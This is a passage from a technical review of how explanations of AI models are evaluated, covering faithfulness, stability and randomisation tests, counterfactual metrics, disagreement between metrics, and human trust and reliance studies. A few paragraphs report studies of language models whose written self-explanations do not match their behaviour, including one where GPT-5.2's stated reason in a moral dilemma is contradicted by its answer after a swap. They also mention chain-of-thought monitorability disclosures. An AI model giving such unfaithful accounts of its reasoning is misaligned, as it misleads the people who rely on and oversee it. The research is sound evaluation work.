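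The main drawback is that the retrained network isn't the one the method explained. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR is more informative about which features matter in the dataset than about a particular model. For example, a heatmap might correctly show that the pneumonia network relied on the metal token. If the evaluator erases the token from every X-ray and retrains, the new network can recognise the hospital from almost any other region. Accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful heatmap gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR may not register redundant features until all of them are gone. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, adds that retraining isn't a controlled experiment, because the fill and new relationships among the erased features can affect the result.

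Deletion without retraining is closer to the right test for an evaluator judging one particular model, even though it gives the model strange inputs. Replacing the deleted part with realistic content helps where possible. For example, the marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues kept the image looking much like an X-ray and left the classifier unchanged.

### Stability

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) showed early on that a small change to an input can change its explanation a great deal. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure of stability, the local Lipschitz estimate:

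L(x) = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over every x′ within distance ε of x

Here e(x) is the list of scores that the explanation method gives for input x, and the double bars denote distance. L is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, within a small neighbourhood of x. A low value means a stable explanation. The neighbourhood has to be small because very different inputs may need very different explanations.

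In the four-feature example, raising x₃ from 1 to 1.5 raises method A's score for that feature from 0.2 to 0.3 and does not change the other scores. The ratio is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Raising x₁ by the same amount gives a ratio of 0.05. No change gives a ratio above 0.2, so L = 0.2 for method A. Method B returns the same four weights for every patient, so its L is 0.

For most explanation methods, nobody can find the maximum by algebra, so the evaluator has to search among nearby inputs and run the method on each. This search may miss the worst case, and it takes a lot of computing. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* used 1,000 images to measure faithfulness but only 100 to measure robustness and run a randomisation test.

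L has no natural pass mark because it depends on the scale of the scores. If method A multiplied all its scores by ten, L would rise from 0.2 to 2, but the features would keep the same ranking. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola only use L to compare methods with one another, and even that requires scores on a common scale.

The same issue can arise with text. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) measured how much word scores changed after edits such as masking words or replacing them with synonyms. Attention maps, which show how heavily the model weighted each word internally, did best of six methods, with an average change as low as 0.0020. But a method that gives every word a small score will show small changes for that reason alone, unless the evaluator rescales the scores first.

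A high L doesn't always count against the explanation method. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves guarantees for several methods, and these guarantees depend on how smooth the model itself is.

### Scrambling the model's weights

An explanation method can be stable because it ignores the model. An edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture, would produce a sensible-looking heatmap for most photographs without using the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced the randomisation test to detect such methods.

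The evaluator draws a heatmap for the trained network, replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, and draws the heatmap again for the same image. In one version, the evaluator randomises the layers cumulatively, usually starting nearest the output. In another, the evaluator randomises each layer separately and leaves the rest intact. A related test compares the original network with one trained on shuffled labels, which has had no chance to learn what the classes look like.

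The heatmap for a trained model should differ from the heatmap for the same model with randomised weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists several ways to compare them, including rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels keep the same order of importance and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated, so a value near 0 is good. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A gradient-based method returns (w₁, w₂) as its explanation, so randomising the weights necessarily changes it. Some popular methods for neural networks were much less sensitive, including guided backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network and keeps only the positive signals.

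Later work weakened that verdict. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images and the task. If a picture contains one object, a heatmap may highlight it whatever the network's weights are. The study therefore put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The heatmaps then highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. A method may fail on ordinary photographs because of the photographs themselves, so an evaluator should try a task like this before rejecting the method.

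*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the original procedure, randomising its network layer by layer. It took the low similarity between heatmaps as a sign that they showed what the model sees. The test can't establish that, because a method that returned random noise would also pass. A pass shows only that the explanation isn't independent of the weights.

### Scoring a counterfactual

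Tests that delete features in order of importance don't work for counterfactual explanations, which don't rank features. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual measures. A counterfactual is valid if the model produces the target output for the changed input. Sparsity is the number of features that changed. Proximity is the total distance they moved, typically the sum of the absolute changes after rescaling each feature. Lower values of sparsity and proximity are better, despite the names.

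Suppose a model labels a patient as high-risk, and the patient has a systolic blood pressure of 150 and a cholesterol level of 240. Blood pressure spans 100 units in the data and cholesterol spans 200, so the evaluator divides each change in a measurement by that measurement's span.

| Proposed change | Model's new output | Valid | Sparsity | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure 120 | Low risk | Yes | 1 | 0.30 |
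| Blood pressure 135, cholesterol 220 | Low risk | Yes | 2 | 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 |
| Blood pressure 145 | High risk | No | 1 | 0.05 |

The first proposal is sparser than the second, but the second is closer to the real patient. Neither measure is enough to decide which is the better explanation. The third proposal is the closest, but it is false because the model would still classify the patient as high-risk.

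If an evaluator averages sparsity and proximity over valid cases only, a method that fails on every hard case can look better than one that finds valid counterfactuals for them, so the evaluator has to report validity too. Liedeker and colleagues ran one common generator on three datasets, and it found a valid counterfactual for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in an obesity dataset and 25 of 60 heart patients.

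A counterfactual can also be valid, sparse and close but describe someone who could not exist. One measure of this problem averages the counterfactual's distance to the five nearest training examples. Another, the oracle score, multiplies the model's probability for the target class by that of a second, independently trained model. A low oracle score may mean that the counterfactual relies on a quirk of the first model, which makes it implausible but not unfaithful to that model.

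### Testing written explanations

A language model's written explanation usually has no scores to sort. Evaluators instead test what it implies about the model's answers to other inputs.

The simplest case is a counterfactual that the model writes itself. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to make predictions from small tables of data, such as whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million. They then asked each model what change would have reversed its prediction, and tested the answer in a fresh conversation. Because they had already run every combination of features, they knew the smallest change that would have worked.

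The models could produce valid counterfactuals or small ones, but rarely both. OpenAI's o3 was valid every time on all three datasets, but its changes exceeded the smallest valid change by 16%, 42% and 50% of the span of the data. When it had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, which is valid but reveals almost nothing about the model's decision boundary. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, average validity on the income dataset fell from 97% to 36%.

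*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to film reviews and pairs of sentences. Across ten open models, each doubling in size added 12 percentage points to the share of edits that flipped the model's answer. Asking the model to identify its reasons before editing made the edits smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked, but less likely to flip the answer. A prompt can therefore make explanations more plausible but less faithful. The edits were generally close to the original text, but the study could not measure how far they were from the smallest edit that would have worked, because that would require testing every possible sentence.

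Another test inserts a word or a hint into the question. A faithful explanation should mention the insertion if it changes the answer, and should not present it as a reason if it doesn't. Without the second condition, a model could pass by mentioning everything. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses this two-part rule as a training reward.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that random insertions produce unnatural questions, much like half-erased images, and that planted hints rarely mislead newer models, which leaves little to measure. It uses a prediction test instead. A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the first model's answer, and predicts how the first model will answer a slightly different question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The second question has to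 be different because an explanation can give away the answer it accompanies, a problem that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also notes.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without the explanation and 82.05% with it. The normalised gain is 9.55 / 27.50, or 34.7%. A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the predictors.

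Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most datasets, the changed question was another real record that differed in at most two features. They averaged the results over five predictors and counted the explanations that led all five to the wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Misled all five predictors |
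|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |

Comparable scores for newer models are hard to find. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but use different measures, and Google DeepMind doesn't report results systematically in its safety framework reports.

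The normalised gain varied widely by topic, at 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model swerved into the men, contrary to its explanation.

A positive gain is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was even smaller for the other four families. They take the difference as evidence that models have some self-knowledge that other models lack. That seems reasonable, but explanations from a model with no access to the first one's workings still produced about nine-tenths of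 the gain. Much of the gain may come from a sensible account of the problem, which a plausible but unfaithful explanation could also provide.

The score also depends on the predictor. Without explanations, the predictors predicted a change of answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where none occurred, and explanations corrected part of this bias. Calculated from the published accuracies, the normalised gain is 34% with Qwen3-32B as the predictor and 23% with the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. A predictor may also solve the question itself and ignore the explanation, a weakness that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) addresses. The prompt in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) tells the predictor to predict the other model's behaviour and not to answer the question, but the predictor may not follow this instruction.

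Randomness in the model also limits test scores. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests should allow for this, since a language model can answer the same question differently across runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a perfect predictor could reach a normalised gain of only 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were around 35%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

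*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the prediction test to real user conversations, running each version of a prompt 30 times. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the results in 26 of 30 runs when explaining a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 run of 30. An explanation based on the parameter names predicts this drop, but one based on poor arithmetic does not.

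They then asked a predictor whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour, with and without help from three tools that read the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models, although similar tools had helped to uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The tools' output usually described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where it did.

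## Checking the metrics and setting the pass mark

Automated tests can filter explanation methods only if their scores measure what evaluators think they measure and someone has decided which scores are good enough. Faithfulness metrics are difficult to check because nobody has a set of neural network explanations whose true faithfulness is known. Akhavan Rahnama points out that asking for such a set is close to a contradiction, because if researchers could read the true importance of each feature off a network, it wouldn't be a black box and nobody would need the explanation method.

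In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) describe the challenge of unverifiability. A metric's score depends on the explanation, so if nobody can verify the explanation, nobody can verify the score either. They conclude that researchers can test whether a metric is reliable (gives consistent results under similar conditions) but not whether it is valid (measures faithfulness). A metric can be reliable without being valid, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives consistent readings whatever the temperature.

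Faithfulness can also be measured in different ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a network gives a patient 0.6 for clouding in at least one lung and adds 0.3 for fluid around the lungs. A patient with clouding in both lungs and fluid around them scores 0.9. Explanation A selects the left lung, and explanation B selects the fluid.

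| Explanation | Score with only the selected part | Score without the selected part |
|---|---|---|
| A (left lung) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B (fluid) | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A is better on sufficiency, because the left lung alone preserves more of the score. B is better on comprehensiveness, because the score falls only when the fluid is removed. Neither result is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that evaluators have to justify their choice of metric by what the reader is supposed to learn from the explanation. For example, a developer who wants to know whether the model would make the same diagnosis without a suspicious cue needs comprehensiveness.

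### Disturbing a metric's inputs

Hedström and colleagues test reliability with MetaQuantus, a procedure that disturbs either the image or the network's weights and then recomputes the metric. A trivial disturbance, such as noise of at most 0.001 on each pixel, leaves the network's prediction unchanged, so a good metric should give similar scores and rank the explanation methods in the same order. A serious disturbance changes the prediction, so the scores should be clearly different and worse. The overall result, from 0 to 1, is the average of four measurements, one for each of these expectations.

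The test covered ten metrics, two for each of five properties. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the overall results ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. The table shows five of the ten metrics. Its last two columns are averages over the image and weight disturbances.

| Metric | Property | Overall | Same rank after a trivial disturbance | Worse score after a serious one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
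| Pixel-Flipping | Faithfulness | 0.70 | 71% | 72% |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Faithfulness | 0.48 | 34% | 51% |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Stability | 0.62 | 91% | 46% |
| Max Sensitivity | Stability | 0.61 | 93% | 23% |
| Complexity | Simplicity | 0.56 | 100% | 17% |

No metric scored 1, but this is less serious than it sounds. One of the four measurements is the average p-value from a test for a difference between the scores before and after a trivial disturbance. When scores differ only by chance, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a metric with harmless random noise would average about 0.5 on this measurement and reach at most about 0.88 overall.

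The last column is also hard to interpret. An explanation method can describe a wrecked network as faithfully as a working one, in which case a valid faithfulness metric should not score its explanations worse. Explanations of a wrecked network also aren't necessarily less stable or less simple.

The ranking column is firmer evidence, and it counts against Faithfulness Correlation. The ImageNet experiment ranked three explanation methods, so a random ranking would put a method in the same place 33% of the time. For Faithfulness Correlation, the figure was 34%. An evaluator who used it to choose a method for a single image would do about as well choosing at random. Averaging over many images would reduce the noise, but the average could still measure the wrong thing.

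### Cases with a known answer

Other researchers build cases in which they know the right explanation. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees, which predict by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature. Their trees examined images of circles, squares and crosses and predicted a number calculated from the count of each shape. The true explanation is the set of pixels the tree tested to reach its prediction. The researchers weighted each pixel by how well its test had sorted the training images and treated the result as perfectly faithful.

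They then ran four faithfulness metrics on 2,000 images with black backgrounds and 2,000 with textured ones. Region Perturbation is a deletion test that erases whole regions. Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate correlate the importance of the erased parts with the change in output. Infidelity is the squared difference between the change in output the explanation predicts and the actual change.

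| Metric | Expected score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of these metrics is reliable enough for real use. But a perfect explanation doesn't always get a perfect score. In the earlier four-feature risk model, the best possible ranking had a deletion area of 0.375, not 0. The weights are also questionable, since a pixel that sorted the training images well may have little effect on the prediction for a particular image.

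The comparison between backgrounds is more convincing because it doesn't depend on knowing the best possible score. The explanations were, by construction, equally correct on both sets of images, yet Faithfulness Correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.30. With a pass mark of 0.5, they would have passed on black backgrounds and failed on textured ones. This is probably because the metrics erase pixels by painting them black, which looks normal on a black background but strange on a textured one. Region Perturbation hardly changed, so the size of this weakness varies between metrics.

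In *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024), the same three researchers tested two stability metrics, Average Sensitivity and Max Sensitivity, which measure the mean and largest change in an explanation across slightly altered copies of the input. For a decision tree, whose explanations they took to be perfectly stable, both metrics gave the ideal score of 0.000. They then replaced the explanations with random noise and expected a score of 1, but the metrics gave 0.010 and 0.011, close to the ideal score.

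The expected score of 1 is doubtful because neither metric has an upper limit. The published formula gives a difference of about 180 between two independent noise maps of 128 × 128 pixels, so the software probably rescaled the result. The experiment still shows that a score of 0.01 means little until the evaluator knows what random noise would score on the same scale.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also provides known explanations, for tables and time series, and *XAI-Units* (2025) does so using models whose inner workings are known. These benchmarks are designed to score explanation methods, but an evaluator could also use their cases to test whether a metric rates the known explanation above a wrong one. A metric that fails such a simple test is suspect, though it may pass and still fail on a real network.

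### How far the metrics disagree

If the metrics all measured faithfulness well, they would rank explanation methods in much the same order. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compares five faithfulness metrics on nine image networks. The table shows three of the metrics for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages that sensitivity over noisy copies of the image. The deletion score is the average fall in output as the evaluator erases pixels from most to least important, so a high score is good here. The gap score compares how the output falls in that order with how it falls in the reverse order.

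| Explanation | Deletion score (higher is better) | Gap score (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | 3.015 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 2.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 2.373 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 2.323 |

A different method scores best on each metric. Some of the margins are small, but Grad-CAM ranks first of the three methods on the gap score and last on the other two metrics. An evaluator who sent only the best method to a study with radiologists would send Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, depending on the metric.

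Across all pairs of networks and methods, the correlation between the deletion score and the gap score was only 0.29, even though the deletion curve is one of the gap score's two inputs. The deletion score was almost unrelated to infidelity (−0.06). The gap score and infidelity agreed moderately (−0.44, negative because low infidelity is good). These correlations mix differences between methods with differences between networks, so they don't show exactly how often two metrics would disagree about the methods for one network.

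*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested whether metrics of the same property agree, using 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics of faithfulness, stability and complexity. For each method, it checked whether the ranks from those metrics were closer together than random ranks would be. On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases about Kernel SHAP and two related methods. For four others, including DeepLIFT and plain occlusion (covering parts of the image in turn), they agreed significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because a test with as few as three metrics for a property can easily miss real agreement. The amount of disagreement was similar across datasets and network designs, so an evaluator can't avoid it by choosing a different network.

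*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) reports that the same methods can rank differently under different test settings, so the settings matter as well as the metric. Developers can therefore choose, perhaps unintentionally, the metric and settings that favour their own method. A filter is more credible if the evaluator fixes both before computing any scores.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025) warns that a metric may stop being a useful check once developers optimise a method for it. Li and colleagues suspect a mild form of this in LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. LIME did well on their text networks, perhaps partly because it works much like a deletion test. An evaluator should therefore include at least one metric that works differently from the explanation method.

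### Choosing a pass mark

*Unifying VXAI* observes that few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation. Lago and colleagues set no threshold in their framework, while Amengual-Alcover and colleagues accept stability scores within the best tenth of the scale.

An absolute mark like this is easy to state but assumes that a score means the same thing everywhere. "The best tenth" also requires a scale with an upper and a lower bound, and Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, note that the two sensitivity metrics have no defined upper bound. The random noise in the stability experiment would have passed a limit of 0.1 on either metric.

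Evaluators can instead compare each method with a baseline on the same network and data. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's deletion score of 0.628 is weak evidence for the method because it is close to the 0.599 for random explanations. Its gap score of 0.424, against 0.008 for random, is much better evidence. *OpenXAI* (2022), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, includes a random baseline for the same purpose.

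Random explanations are easy to beat, though. Even an edge detector, which ignores the network, would probably beat them on many photographs, because edges tend to lie on objects. A stricter evaluator could also require a method to beat an edge detector. Comparing methods only with one another is riskier, because one always comes first even if all are poor.

The evaluator must also decide whether the pass mark applies to the average score or to nearly every explanation. Suppose method A scores 0.7 on each of 100 X-rays, while method B scores 0.9 on 75 of them and 0.1 on the other 25. Both average 0.7, so both pass a mark of 0.6, but a quarter of B's heatmaps are badly wrong. In practice, scores vary widely between images. In the decision-tree study, Faithfulness Correlation on black backgrounds had a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.30.

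Pereira and colleagues report Max Sensitivity alongside Average Sensitivity because an acceptable average can hide one large change in an explanation. But a limit on the worst result gets harder to meet as the test includes more X-rays. If each X-ray has a 1% chance of a bad score, a test on 100 X-rays will include at least one bad score 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Requiring a fixed share of X-rays to score above the mark, such as 95%, rejects method B without making a larger test harder to pass.

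When a method scores close to the pass mark, noise in the metric can determine whether it passes. Many metrics use random sampling, so their scores vary from run to run. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) measured this noise by computing two versions of one metric 100 times on each of 256 images. On detailed photographs, the version that worked with whole segments of the image was much less noisy than the original. An evaluator can run the same test on a smaller scale and treat any method whose score is within the noise range of the pass mark as undecided instead of failing it.

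### Requiring several metrics to agree

Because no single metric is trustworthy, researchers commonly recommend using several. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises evaluators to choose diverse metrics and report where they disagree. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) adds that faithfulness should not be the only criterion, since faithfulness metrics are in doubt. This is good advice for a report, but a filter also needs a rule that turns several scores into one decision. The obvious rule, that a method must pass every test, is very strict.

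Suppose each of five tests passes a good method 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, and their errors are independent. A good method then has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing all five.

| Rule | Good methods that pass | Bad methods that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 90% | 30% |
| All five tests | 59% | 0.2% |
| At least four of five | 92% | 3% |
| At least three of five | 99% | 16% |

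Requiring a method to pass all five tests removes almost every bad method but also rejects about 40% of the good ones. Allowing one failure keeps more good methods than a single test does and still removes nearly all the bad ones. The best rule depends on how serious each kind of error is. If a study with radiologists is expensive and there are many candidates, losing some good methods may be acceptable. With only three or four candidates, requiring all five passes could easily leave no methods to study.

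Real tests are not independent. The share of good methods that pass the strict rule could range from 50%, if the five tests' failures never overlap, to 90%, if all five fail the same good methods. The moderate correlations that Li and colleagues found suggest a figure in between. Overlap lets more good methods pass, but metrics that share a weakness, such as a reliance on half-erased images, will also pass the same bad methods.

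Averaging the scores avoids a strict rule but creates other problems. Li and colleagues rescale each metric relative to the methods they are comparing, then combine the results. A method's combined score therefore changes when another method is added, so it can't serve as a fixed pass mark. Klein and colleagues rank the methods on each metric, then report each method's average rank and its spread. A middling average with a wide spread shows that a method ranks well on some metrics and badly on others, which the average alone would hide.

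Voting and averaging make sense only among metrics that measure the same property. A method that is stable, simple and plausible but unfaithful shouldn't pass by three votes to one. An evaluator could instead require a method to pass at least four of five faithfulness tests and a separate stability test. At the error rates above, a good method would meet both requirements 83% of the time.

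## Measuring trust with human subjects

An explanation method that passes the automated tests goes on to a study with people. Researchers often say that such a study measures trust, but they use the word for both an attitude and a behaviour. Strictly, trust is the attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system when mistakes have consequences. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output, such as accepting or overriding a diagnosis. A radiologist may trust a system but override it because of something in the patient's history, or accept an answer she distrusts because she has no time to check it.

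Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues argue in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024) that recording only behaviour does not really measure trust. Evaluators still have a good reason to record behaviour, because a patient's care, for example, depends on the radiologist's decision rather than on their opinion of the system.

### Trust questionnaires

Most researchers measure the attitude of trust with a questionnaire. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI do so. The most common questionnaire is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. It has 12 statements, five negative and seven positive. The version for AI includes "The AI is deceptive" and "The AI is dependable". People rate each statement from 1, "not at all", to 7, "extremely". In the original research, trust and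 distrust had a correlation of about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues treated them as opposite ends of one dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores of the negative statements and average all 12.

Hoffman and colleagues later combined items from several older questionnaires into a scale for explainable AI. It has eight statements, rated from 1 to 5, and only one is negative.

Scharowski and colleagues tested both scales on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one of which worked well while the other failed. The failing chatbot gave wrong answers, for example that the sky is brown, and the failing car appeared not to slow for a pedestrian. The table shows the average ratings on the scale by Jian and colleagues, with the positive and negative statements scored separately.

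| AI in the video | Trust (1 to 7) | Distrust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Working chatbot | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Failing chatbot | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Working car | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Failing car | 2.06 | 4.95 |

Both kinds of statement therefore distinguished good systems from bad ones, but a single dimension fitted the answers poorly. It scored 0.157 on an index of misfit for which the researchers wanted a value below 0.06. After they dropped two weak statements, a model with separate dimensions for trust and distrust scored 0.110. That still missed the target, but the model met the targets on two other indices. A single dimension fitted the scale by Hoffman and colleagues acceptably, at 0.073.

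Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust as two scores. If the two are averaged, a middling score could come from someone who actively distrusts the system or from someone who knows too little about it to have a view. A person can also hold both attitudes at once, such as by trusting a chatbot to write poems while checking every scientific reference it provides. The researchers acknowledge that distrust may appear as a separate dimension partly because people tend to answer negatively worded statements differently, whatever the subject.

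The experiment is weaker evidence that either scale can compare explanation methods. A working chatbot is easy to tell from one that gets the colour of the sky wrong, but two heatmap methods applied to the same model may differ only slightly. The participants also watched the systems rather than using them. An evaluator can use these questionnaires to find out what people think of a system, but a small difference in ratings between two methods needs support from data on how people behave.

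### Appropriate reliance

Researchers often count higher trust as a success. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 user studies and found that explanations had no positive effect on trust in about half of the relevant studies. Even a reliable increase in trust would be weak evidence that the explanations are good. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, point out that total trust is adequate only if the model is never wrong. If a model is wrong about one patient in ten, a doctor who trusts it completely will accept all of those errors.

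A better target is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting correct ones. An explanation that makes a system look more convincing may reduce under-reliance while increasing over-reliance, so a study has to measure both.

Matching the overall level of trust to the model's accuracy isn't enough. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a doctor accepts 90% of its outputs, chosen at random. Out of 100 outputs, the doctor will on average accept 81 of the 90 right ones and 9 of the 10 wrong ones, even though the level of trust matches the model's accuracy.

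The simplest behavioural measure is the share of outputs that people accept, which Lai and Tan used in 2019. Its weakness is that people can agree with an output without relying on it. A radiologist who ignored the system would still agree with it whenever it reached the same diagnosis.

To get around this, researchers can ask participants for an answer, show them the model's output, and then let them change their answer. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) measured trust separately by how often participants changed their answers and by their own ratings. Esposito, Desolda and Lanzilotti, in *Toward a Human-Centered Metric for Evaluating Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, also base their metric on changes in people's decisions.

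Only the cases where a participant's first answer differs from the model's are informative. Suppose a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses and disagrees with the model on 20 of them. The model is right in 12 of the 20, and the doctor switches to its answer in 9 of those, correcting 9 diagnoses. The doctor also switches in 6 of the 8 cases where the model is wrong, turning 6 correct diagnoses into errors. The doctor switches three-quarters of the time in both groups, which shows heavy reliance on the model but no sign of telling its right outputs from its wrong ones.

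Trust ratings sometimes match behaviour. *Assessing and Quantifying Perceived Trust* (2026) reports a moderate to strong correlation between clinicians' perceived trust and how far they shifted their diagnoses after using a model. But this measure also counts a shift towards a wrong diagnosis as trust, so the correlation doesn't show that the trust was appropriate.

Asking participants for a first answer may also improve the behaviour the evaluator is trying to measure. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people performed best when they had to decide before seeing the recommendation, probably because a recommendation that conflicted with their own answer made them think. Doctors who see the model's output first in their daily work may rely on it more than such a study suggests.

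### A confusion matrix for trust

Three of the researchers behind the XAIHealth framework helped develop a measure that combines trust with correctness. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and colleagues, 2024) proposed the measure, and *Toward a novel measure of user trust in XAI systems* (2026) revised it. For each case, the participant sees a prediction with its explanation and accepts or rejects the pair without knowing the right answer. The evaluator then sorts the cases into four groups.

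| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant trusts it | TT | TF |
| Participant does not trust it | UT | UF |

TF counts over-trust and UT counts under-trust. The measure then borrows three standard scores from machine learning:

precision = TT / (TT + TF)

recall = TT / (TT + UT)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of trusted predictions that were correct, so over-trust lowers it. Recall is the share of correct predictions that the participant trusted, so under-trust lowers it. F1 is high only when both are high.

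The 2026 paper swaps precision and recall in places. For example, it says that a user who trusts every prediction will get perfect precision and much lower recall, but its definitions and results give the opposite. The 2024 version defined the two terms the other way round, so these sentences are probably left over from it. F1 is the same under either set of definitions.

The paper illustrates the measure with three hypothetical users of a model that is right in 50 of 100 cases. The last column of the table shows the measure Lai and Tan used, which is simply the share of predictions that were trusted.

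| Hypothetical user | TT | TF | UT | UF | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts exactly the right predictions | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Trusts every prediction | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Trusts a single right prediction | 1 | 0 | 49 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

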